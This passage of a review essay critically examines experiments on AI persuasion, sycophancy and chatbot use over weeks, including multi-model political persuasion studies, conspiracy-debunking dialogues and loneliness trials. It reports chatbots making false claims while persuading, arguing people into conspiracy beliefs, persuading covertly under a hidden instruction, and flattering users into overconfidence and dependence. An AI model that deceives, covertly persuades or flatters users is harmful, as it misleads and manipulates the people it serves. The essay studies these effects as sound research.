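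Instructions have a different weakness. They make demand characteristics about as strong as they can be. If a researcher tells someone that a chatbot is caring and then asks how caring it is, the person may just repeat the description. They may also reasonably rely on it, because after a ten-minute chat it could be the best evidence they have. In either case, a high rating wouldn't show that the person experienced the chatbot differently.

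A better test would measure something the instruction didn't mention, such as whether people follow the chatbot's advice when it is wrong. Researchers could also describe the chatbot as caring, then make it behave coldly and see how long people keep believing the description. If people soon changed their minds, the instruction would have given them little more than a first impression. If they kept explaining the coldness away, a company's description of its chatbot could have a lasting effect on how customers see it.

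## Large experiments on AI persuasion

While most experiments on human-like design change how a chatbot comes across, persuasion experiments change its goal and measure whether people agree with it more afterwards. They include some of the largest and best-planned studies of how people respond to AI, and they leave little doubt that a chatbot can shift stated opinions in a single conversation. They are much weaker evidence about how chatbots affect votes, or people who aren't being paid to listen.

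### How the experiments work

A participant rates how far they agree with a statement, such as a proposal to raise the minimum wage, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns them at random to one of two chats. In one, an AI has instructions to argue for the statement. In the other, an AI talks about something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. The participant rates the statement again straight afterwards, and in the better studies the researchers come back weeks or months later to ask once more. The effect is a simple difference:

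effect = average final rating after the persuasive chat − average final rating after the neutral chat

The neutral chat matters because ratings can change without any persuasion. People recruited for holding an extreme view tend to give a slightly milder answer the second time, whatever happens in between, and without a comparison group this would look like persuasion. Adjusting for the first rating also makes the estimate more precise, because much of the variation in final ratings comes from where people started.

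This design avoids most of the faults that undermined social priming. People read arguments and find some of them convincing, so the explanation doesn't need a chain of unnoticed steps from a cue to an action. The samples are also far larger. With 5,000 people in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.02, so an effect as small as 0.04 can be statistically significant, whereas the ten-per-group example needed an effect of 0.94. Researchers usually preregister these experiments, and some cover many topics so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice of material.

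Demand characteristics are still a problem, because anyone who rates a statement, hears an AI argue for it and then rates it again can guess what the researchers hope to see. This can't easily explain why one chatbot persuades people more than another, since the purpose is equally obvious with both, although people might humour a good argument more than a bad one. Politeness also can't easily explain effects that last for months. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people gave their real name and email address to a campaign group, which they seem unlikely to have done just to please the researchers.

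### Nineteen models and 707 issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest project of this kind. In three preregistered experiments, UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The published sample size of 76,977 includes repeat participation by some of the 42,357 people who took part. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average persuasive conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

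Between 2% and 4% of participants dropped out after being randomly assigned to a group, and the rate was slightly higher in some groups than in others. Uneven dropout can undo the benefits of random assignment, so the researchers repeated their analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results held.

A persuasive conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 9 points towards the AI's side on the agreement scale, while a 200-word message by the same model moved them 6. A 9-point effect doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides. In the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues, the two measures gave quite different figures. An open conversation moved people by 0.49 on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a 100-point scale, but it shifted support for a monthly payment by 21 percentage points.

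Having established that the conversations worked, Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors tested what made them work better.

| Change | Extra effect (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Persuasion training, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Persuasion training, company models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
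| Ten times more computing power in training (projected) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Giving the model personal data | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The persuasion training in the table used a reward model, a second AI trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies change minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. Training a chatbot to imitate the most successful conversations, without this selection step, barely increased its persuasiveness.

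In their summary, the researchers report gains of "as much as" 51% from this kind of training and 27% from prompting. The 27% is the average gain from the facts-and-evidence instruction, but the 51% is the top of a range. Based on the averages in the table, the reward model added about 32% to the open models and only 6% to the models that companies had already trained heavily themselves.

Making a model larger increased its persuasiveness less than many people had feared. Among models that the researchers trained in the same way, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.8 points. Among the companies' own models, the estimate was 0.3 points (interval −1.2 to 1.9), so size may or may not matter there. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. OpenAI's changes to the later training apparently had a larger effect than would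 be expected from a hundredfold increase in scale.

The researchers estimated the most that current methods could achieve by picking the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These conversations shifted people's views by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among those who had disagreed at the start. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

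### Did the facts do the persuading?

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that chatbots persuade mainly by making many checkable claims. Only part of this argument rests on random assignment. The researchers randomized whether people had a persuasive chat, which model they talked to, which of eight strategies it used, and whether it had extra training or personal data. We can therefore be confident that telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Some strategies that sound more psychologically astute, such as appealing to a person's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

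But the researchers did not assign the number of claims. Strategies that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77, and each extra claim went with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The correlation is based on only eight strategies, so its interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. A model told to use evidence may also write longer, more confident or better organised replies, and any of these could explain the extra persuasion. The results on model size have a similar weakness, since large models differ from small ones in more than size.

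A later experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, comes closer to a direct test. It limited some AIs to replies of about 50 words, sent after a delay of about a minute and a half. This cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from around 37 to 12 and reduced persuasion by 4.2 points, so the amount an AI can write probably matters. But the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims at once, so the experiment doesn't show that making fewer claims reduced persuasion.

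The persuasive AIs also made false claims. In the 2025 experiments, another AI fact-checked the claims and rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers assigned this instruction at random, so it caused the drop in accuracy.

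False claims may not be more persuasive in themselves. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than the truth. The false claims probably appear because a model pushed to make more and more claims runs out of good ones. People don't seem to notice them. In the later experiments with human persuaders, the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how far participants felt that their partner had lied.

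The facts-and-evidence instruction has not helped in every experiment. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested exactly the same instruction on two American issues and found no overall benefit. GPT-4.1 was less persuasive with the instruction, moving 12.7% of people to its side compared with 17.1% without it. In the first experiment, the gains for the other three models were small enough to be chance. In the petition experiments, giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. "Facts persuade" is therefore a reasonable summary for opinions and for many models, but not for AI persuasion in general.

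### Three elections

People's choice between two famous candidates ought to be harder to shift than their views on political issues they rarely think about. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could shift that choice, using preregistered experiments on the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant had a short chat with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. A further experiment covered a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

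The chats changed candidate preferences in all three countries, and the changes were larger than researchers usually find for video adverts. In the United States, pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris supporters towards Trump and pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump supporters towards Harris, so a general drift of opinion in one direction can't explain the result. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later, which is close to the figure from the UK experiments.

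These are strong conceptual replications because they tested the same idea with different voters, in countries with different party systems, and on opinions that people presumably cared about. Arguments about policy again worked better than arguments about the candidates' character. According to Nature Asia (2025), AIs that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to be truthful. That pattern could come from what the models had learned, the arguments available for those candidates, or how the fact-checkers judged accuracy.

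The outcomes were what participants said about the candidates and how they intended to vote. As Nature Asia points out, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it's unclear whether the effects would appear in a real campaign.

Rand and Hause Lin are authors of both the election experiments and the 2025 UK experiments. This is a reason for caution, because original authors had much more success than independent teams in the close replications of social priming. But independent teams have also found the main effect here. Chen and his colleagues at Yale, none of whom were authors of either paper, ran two experiments with 19,145 people. They tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found persuasive effects with all of them. Velez and colleagues also found a large effect from an open conversation, though Kalla worked on both that project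 and the Yale one.

On immigration, the Yale team also made a fairer comparison with adverts by randomly assigning people in the same experiment to a chat or a campaign video. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees was 20 percentage points higher after a chat, and 13.5 points higher after the campaign video, than after an unrelated video. The chat may have had a larger effect partly because people spent longer on it, since the AI typically wrote more than 600 words and the campaign video lasted under a minute.

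### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories seem an even harder test, since psychologists have often argued that people believe them to meet emotional needs and so resist evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, responding to the reasons each person had given. The control group discussed an unrelated topic with the AI.

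Belief in the theory fell by about 20% compared with the control group. On a 100-point scale, that would take someone from 80 to 64, so a typical participant became less sure but did not necessarily stop believing. The effect was still there two months later. Belief in other conspiracy theories that the AI hadn't discussed also fell, which is hard to explain if people had only learned a few facts about one event.

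In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their participant screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public data. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 2,044 conspiracy believers, in which the reduction was still about 20%. They made the corrections themselves, but published the code and data that others need to check them.

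Earlier checks may need repeating. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) reanalyzed the original data long before the correction, so it presumably included the faulty rows. Its conclusion may still be right, but a reanalysis can't correct an error that was already in the dataset. New experiments are more useful here. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who wasn't an author, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). That is encouraging, but a remark to a reporter is weaker evidence than published methods and effect sizes.

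Rand, Pennycook and Costello's own list, *Human-AI dialogue research*, shows that most of the published follow-ups come from the original team and its collaborators. Some of them test specific weaknesses in the first paper. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. In the original study, people explained their belief at length before rating it, which might have talked them into a higher first rating, so one of the new versions had them rate the belief before explaining it.

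*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports another experiment, run about a week after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in Pennsylvania in July 2024, when many facts were still unknown. The researchers switched to Google's Gemini and gave a quarter of participants plain written information instead of a chat, which helps show whether people need a conversation or just a good fact sheet. A study published by ADL, the American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, extended the method to antisemitic conspiracy theories, where prejudice might make people less open to evidence. A review cited by Velez and colleagues found an average reduction in belief of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of this kind.

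The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. They chose undecided people because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. They left out a neutral chat because earlier control groups had barely changed their minds. The experiment can therefore show that the two AIs had different effects, but measuring how much each one changed people's beliefs requires assuming that a neutral chat would have had little effect. Participants who had heard false claims later had a second conversation in which the AI corrected those claims.

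Given this result, the debunking studies are good evidence that people respond to detailed arguments, but much weaker evidence that true claims are more persuasive than false ones.

### Does personal data help?

Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive a chatbot becomes when it knows personal details such as someone's age, politics and worries. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises the evidence on both sides. Messages tailored to people's personalities or values have sometimes beaten generic ones, and GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic facts about its opponent. Other large studies found that personal data added little to a good generic prompt.

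Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers compared. In the GPT-4 debate study by Salvi and colleagues, the much-quoted 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion compares GPT-4 with personal data to human debaters. The figure therefore combines the value of the data with any other advantage that GPT-4 has over people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mistakenly presents it as the gain over an AI without personal data. An increase in odds can also sound larger than the change in probability. If 30% of people had moved towards a human debater, an 81.2% increase in the odds would mean that about 44% moved towards GPT-4.

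The 2025 UK experiments isolated the effect of personal data by randomly assigning whether the same kind of chatbot received it. The researchers tried putting people's opinions and reasons into the prompt, training models on personal details, and using those details to select replies. Personal data increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none of the methods added more than one point.

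Sample size probably explains some of the disagreement too. Suppose final ratings vary by about 15 points after adjusting for people's starting opinions. An experimenter would then need about 19,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.43 points. With 150 per group, only an observed benefit of 3.4 points or more would be statistically significant, which is about eight times the true one. A set of small studies would therefore contain mostly null results and a few large estimated benefits, even if the true benefit were the same in every study.

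Tailoring may still be useful despite the UK result. In a conversation, people explain what they think, and even a chatbot with no data on them can tailor its replies to that. The conspiracy dialogues depended on this kind of tailoring. Personal data may therefore be more useful for a single advert or email, where the persuader gets no reply to learn from. The benefit of targeting may also depend on the topic. Velez and colleagues describe an earlier study of written messages by Tappin and colleagues. In that study, random messages moved opinion on basic income about as well as targeted ones, but only targeted messages clearly shifted opinion on an immigration policy.

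The distinction matters for safety policy. On this evidence, a rule that stopped chatbots from using personal data to argue about politics would remove only about a twentieth of a conversation's persuasive effect, though it might be justified on privacy grounds.

### Do AI labels weaken the effect?

Labelling AI-written messages is a popular proposal, but it probably does little to reduce persuasion. The consent form in the UK experiments warned people that they might talk to an AI, and participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects in both occurred despite some disclosure. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a preregistered experiment with 955 people, Boissin and colleagues tested the opposite possibility, that the chatbot persuaded people because they saw AI as neutral or expert. The chatbot reduced conspiracy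 beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human.

Labels do affect how people feel about a conversation. In an experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, people felt less close to their partner when the partner was labeled as AI. Yin and colleagues, cited in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), found that an AI label made people feel less heard. If people judge an argument mainly by its content, it makes sense that a label would weaken a relationship more than an argument.

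More specific warnings may do better. Velez and colleagues cite two experiments. In one, by DiGiuseppe and Robison, people found a language model less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. In the other, by Orchinik and Rand, a brief lesson about AI offered some protection. This would fit how people treat human sources, since knowing that a lobbyist wrote a pamphlet is more useful than knowing only that a person did.

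### Against human persuaders

Whether AI persuades better than people depends on which people it is compared with. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared several kinds of human persuader in typed conversations about the same political issues. They included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, 19 professional canvassers, and the top tenth of the 1,154 entrants to a persuasion tournament.

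| Human persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers gave the human debaters a fair chance. The debaters chose the issues, had eight paid hours to prepare and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they spent another eight hours studying their earlier conversations and what the AI would have written in their place. Even so, no debater's estimated persuasive effect was higher than the AI's average.

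The debaters tied with the AI only when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. The AI's lead in these experiments may therefore come more from how much and how fast it could write than from wisdom or charm. The debaters also couldn't talk quickly, read a face or draw on being a real person from the same town, as a canvasser on a doorstep can.

Canvassers from the same firm also competed with an AI to raise money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had collected for. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. When participants got another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

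The changes in opinion had mostly faded as well. Among the people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. An effect lasting that long is still notable for a typed conversation of about 14 minutes, but the AI's lead over humans had shrunk to 1.5 points.

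These findings seem to conflict with *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. But insufficient evidence of a difference isn't evidence that they are equal, and earlier studies used weaker models. The Yale team had previously found no significant difference between Claude 3.5 and human campaign material, then found a clear advantage for newer models in a similar setting. Because the meta-analysis averages results across several years of AI progress, it doesn't describe any particular system, and the large direct experiment is the better guide to current models in long, typed conversations.

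### Flattering and agreeable chatbots

In most of these experiments, an AI argues with people, but chatbots in ordinary use more often agree with them, which AI researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people on disputes with others, including real ones from participants' own lives. Compared with people who got a less flattering response, those who got a flattering one became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more eager to use it again.

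The result is plausible, but the mechanism is as unresolved as in the other persuasion experiments. The experiment compared a flattering response with a less flattering one, so some of the difference could come from criticism making people humbler. The researchers also measured only what people said they would do, and it is much easier to say you will apologise than to do it. A follow-up that questioned both sides of the dispute a few weeks later would be much more convincing.

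*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments on politics with 3,285 people. Short chats with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable one. This could make flattery a bigger practical concern than open persuasion, because users have little reason to avoid a chatbot that agrees with them.

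*Sensed but Not Told* describes recent experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and personality while it asked for charitable donations. These changes affected how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic it seemed, but had no consistent effect on whether they donated.

### From paid conversations to ordinary use

Nearly all of these participants were online survey workers who had agreed to read and respond to an AI, and that willingness may be part of the effect. When Velez and colleagues tested conversations about basic income on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, one model moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations and another by 0.82. In their main experiment, with registered voters who had used the chatbot service for weeks, an open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The set-ups may have differed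 in other ways, but the gap is a reason not to apply a figure from survey workers directly to an electorate.

Outside a study, AI persuasion also depends on whether people have these conversations at all. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American users' conversations with its model Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and in 0.01% users asked for advice on whom to vote for.

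The eight weeks of stealth persuasion failed partly for this reason, but rarity wasn't the only problem. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard at least one argument by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, we can estimate how far each of them moved:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People who had more stealth conversations weren't more persuaded. The arguments were probably too slight, since a typical stealth conversation had about 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Arguing harder would have made the chatbot easier to detect. Even this restrained version made people slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

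This is good evidence that a company could not easily sway its users with a hidden instruction, at least on one issue over eight weeks. It's less reassuring about a company that trained its model to persuade, or about a campaign that got people to talk to a chatbot openly.

Behaviour is the other large gap. The petition experiments show that AI can get people to act, but it increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause and changed attitudes mainly among those who didn't. A chatbot that raises signatures by 20 points may therefore be prompting sympathisers more than converting opponents. That could still matter in an election, where persuading supporters to turn out can be as useful as changing minds.

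None of these experiments recorded whether or how participants voted, and a rough calculation shows why it would be unwise to guess the effect on an election. If 5% of voters had a conversation that moved them 10 points, the average shift across the electorate would be half a point. If only 14% of that remained several months later, as in the longest follow-up, the shift would be less than a tenth of a point. But the effect of a conversation on the eve of the election would fade much less before the vote, and a campaign could target the few places where the result was close. In the United States, researchers could use public records to check whether participants voted, but not for whom.

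## Randomised trials of chatbot use over days and weeks

Most persuasion experiments involve a single conversation, which may be long enough to change an opinion but can't show whether someone grows attached to a chatbot or comes to depend on it. To test that, researchers have to assign people to use a chatbot for days or weeks and see how they feel at the end. In the trials so far, a few weeks of daily chatting has usually made little difference to loneliness, while friendlier chatbots have made people somewhat more attached to them.

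### What the extra weeks add

Longer trials let researchers measure effects after the novelty has worn off. In a four-week experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that people at first rated the relationship-seeking versions of the model 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the friendly versions had become less appealing and the cold ones more appealing. Testing only first conversations would have overestimated the lasting appeal of friendliness almost threefold.

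Other effects take time to appear. After a month, the model's friendliness affected whether people chose to say goodbye to it, but it had no detectable effect in a separate study by Kirk and colleagues in which people talked to the model only once.

In long trials, people drop out, sometimes more from one group than another, and other things in participants' lives change during the study. Lonely new students given a chatbot by their university in September might be less lonely in October because they have had a month to make friends.

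A control group goes through the same month, but what it does in that month determines what the trial can show.

| Comparison group | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| People with no daily task | The effect of the chatbot plus a daily routine and attention from researchers |
| People with another task, such as journaling | Whether the chatbot does more than that task, which may itself help or harm |
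| People who talk to a human | Whether a chatbot is as good as company |
| People with a different chatbot | Whether a feature matters, but not whether chatbots help or harm overall |
| Users who carry on as normal | What giving up AI does to people who already use it |

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), compared chatbots only with other chatbots. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each combining one of three ways of talking to the chatbot with one of three kinds of topic.

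Some people typed to the chatbot, some spoke to a neutral voice, and others spoke to an expressive voice designed to be emotionally engaging. Some could discuss whatever they liked, some got a new personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and others got a new impersonal topic each day, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use that harms the user.

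The researchers wrote in the March 2025 abstract that voice chatbots "initially appeared beneficial" in reducing loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank at high levels of use. "Initially" seems to refer to people who used the chatbot little, not to the first few days. They also reported that personal topics slightly increased loneliness. In the October 2025 abstract, they reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes.

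Both versions describe the same 981 people, so the change must lie in the analysis or in how the researchers interpreted it. The later abstract doesn't explain the change, but a weakness in the March analysis could have made voice look beneficial when it wasn't. The researchers compared voice and text users after adjusting for how long each person chatted, even though the assigned condition itself affected how long people chatted. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.6 and engaging-voice users 6.2.

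Suppose that lonelier people chat for longer, and that voice adds a minute to everyone's daily total without affecting loneliness. A voice user who chats for six minutes a day would have typed for only five, and is therefore probably less lonely than a text user who chats for six. Comparing the two makes voice look as if it reduces loneliness. Random assignment makes the whole groups comparable, but not subgroups selected by something people did afterwards.

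The March p-values also look too small. The neutral voice appeared to lower loneliness by 0.04 (p = 0.005). If that means 0.04 points on the four-point scale, it is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. With some 327 people in each group, and assuming that scores varied about as much at the end as at the start, a gap that small would be unlikely to give a p-value much below 0.16. Counting several measurements from one person as if they came from different people can make p-values too small, though there may be another explanation.

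Anyone who cites this trial as evidence that voice chatbots reduce loneliness is relying on a result the researchers have dropped from their abstract. The null result is moderately informative about the effects of voice and topic, since a trial with groups of that size can reliably detect differences of about 0.2 standard deviations. The trial can't show whether ChatGPT itself made people more or less lonely, because everyone used it. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the researchers point out that holidays or the time of year could have caused that.

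The participants also weren't the people regulators worry about most. About 72% had never used a companion chatbot, and after a week the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another outcome from the same trial and the same 981 participants, so it isn't an independent replication. Over the 28 days, participants came to prefer AI more, and humans less, for talking about personal issues, but only when their conversations turned personal. Researchers assigned the topics, but participants partly controlled how personal a conversation became, so any comparison based on what they actually said is correlational.

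### Heavier use was a choice

The most often repeated result from the MIT and OpenAI trial is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. This held in all nine conditions and appears in both versions of the abstract.

The researchers randomised how people talked to the chatbot and what they talked about, but participants decided how long to continue beyond the five minutes. The average was 5.3 minutes a day and the highest was almost 28. The findings about daily usage are therefore not randomised results, though they are easy to mistake for them because they come from a randomised trial. In the March version, the researchers encouraged this mistake by writing in a heading that daily usage "impacts loneliness and socialization".

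Chatting for longer may make people lonelier, but they may also chat for longer because they are already lonely. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which only partly solves this problem. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also spend more time talking to ChatGPT, and their loneliness at the start of the month wouldn't predict either change.

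To test whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to assign the amount of use, for instance by asking one group to chat for five minutes a day and another for thirty. Not everyone would comply, but researchers could still compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other. Until someone does this, the correlation between heavy use and harm is a reason to study heavy users more closely, and perhaps for a company to check on them, but it can't show how much a time limit would help.

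### A chatbot, a stranger or a journal

Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know. Others chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to act like a caring friend. The rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

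Only the students who texted another person were less lonely afterwards. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students felt less negative after talking to it than after journaling, but it reduced loneliness no more than journaling did. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it. Students did respond to empathy more often when it came from a person, which fits her explanation, but the researchers didn't test it by assigning some students to give support and others not to.

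Another, simpler explanation is that a fellow first-year student can become a friend, or at least someone to recognise on campus, and a chatbot can't, however well it writes.

"No more effective than journaling" doesn't mean "equally effective". If the three groups were the same size, each had about 99 students, or fewer if some dropped out. The smallest difference that two groups of 99 have an 80% chance of detecting is:

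d = 2.8 × √(2/99) ≈ 0.40

(The 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance threshold with the 80% chance.) The students completed the loneliness scale both before and after the trial, which makes smaller differences detectable. If the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.7, the detectable difference would fall to about 0.28. Even then, the trial would have had only about an even chance of detecting a true benefit of 0.2, and a benefit of that size would be worth having from something so cheap. To conclude that Sam and a journal work equally well, researchers would need a test that could rule out such a benefit.

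The finding that only the human-contact group improved can also mislead, because the fall in one group can be significant and the fall in another non-significant even when the two groups differ very little. The claim that human contact helps more than a chatbot therefore depends on comparing those two groups directly, and a replication should make that comparison its main test.

The researchers say the study doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, notes that students have many chances to meet others. An isolated elderly person with nobody to text might benefit more from a chatbot.

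### Does anthropomorphism carry the effect?

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a popular commercial companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. After 21 days, 155 people remained, split almost equally between the groups. Guingrich and Graziano had preregistered their hypotheses and their decision to analyse only people who finished.

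The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect people said the activity had on their relationships. With about 78 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, or a little over 0.3 with the same adjustment for earlier measurements. The result makes a large average effect in either direction unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

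The chatbot also didn't seem especially habit-forming. Among people who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 62% of the Wordle group said they had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika group said they had kept chatting. Wordle is a demanding comparison, since millions of people play it voluntarily. The result still counts against the idea that a few weeks with a companion chatbot will hook most people, but it isn't evidence about people who seek one out.

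Guingrich and Graziano argue that their null averages hide a mechanism. People who wanted company at the start saw Replika as more human-like, and people who saw it as more human-like reported a greater impact on their relationships. From this the researchers calculated an indirect effect:

(wanting company → anthropomorphism) × (anthropomorphism → reported impact) = 0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16

They conclude that chatbots affect people's social lives through anthropomorphism. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) repeats this conclusion, saying that the analysis "reveals" it. But the calculation has the same flaw as the one in the experiment on AI presenters and sleep advice, because nobody assigned participants to anthropomorphize Replika more or less, and they rated its humanity and its impact in the same surveys.

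Some players in the word-game group attributed a little mind to the games, and those who attributed more also reported a greater social impact from playing. This link was 0.31, almost identical to the 0.30 for Replika. Word games are unlikely to affect family relationships by seeming conscious. It is more likely that some people give higher ratings to everything, and if so, the same habit could account for much of the link in the Replika group.

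The groups did differ in the first part of the chain, where wanting company predicted anthropomorphism of Replika (0.54) but not of word games (0.08). This result is more convincing because participants reported their wish for company before they knew which task they would get. It fits the theory that people see minds where they want company, although loneliness didn't predict anthropomorphism here either. However, the correlation comes from only 78 people and could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6.

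Other results in the paper also weaken the proposed mechanism. Anthropomorphism predicted only people's opinion of what the chatbot had done for them, and those who thought it was more human had a more positive opinion. It didn't predict scores on the 18-question social health scale, which asked about people's lives without mentioning the chatbot. The direction of the data therefore doesn't support the researchers' remark that their finding "may be cause for concern".

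A proper test of anthropomorphism's effects would randomise how human the chatbot seems. Kirk and colleagues came close, although their manipulation also changed how warm the chatbot was. Their relationship-seeking versions made AI seem much more conscious to users, but had almost no effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection (0.04 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10). If anthropomorphism strongly affected people's social lives, some sign of this should have appeared among 2,000 people over a month.

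### Studies in which chatbots eased loneliness

Kirk and colleagues also cite more encouraging work by De Freitas and colleagues, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one experiment, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, people who used an AI companion felt less lonely over a week.

These results needn't conflict with the null ones, because a conversation can make someone feel less lonely right afterwards without making them less lonely a few weeks later. The UBC students felt better after talking to Sam but were no less lonely after two weeks. Kirk's participants were also in a better mood after talking to a friendly model than after talking to a cold one, but this effect shrank over the month and didn't improve their general emotional health.

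The trials also differ in their comparison activities and duration. Watching a video takes no effort and involves no exchange, whereas writing a journal or solving a puzzle may do a little good, which makes it harder for a chatbot to do better. A week may be too short for the novelty to fade. Asking people how lonely they feel just after they have talked to a "companion" also strongly hints at the expected answer.

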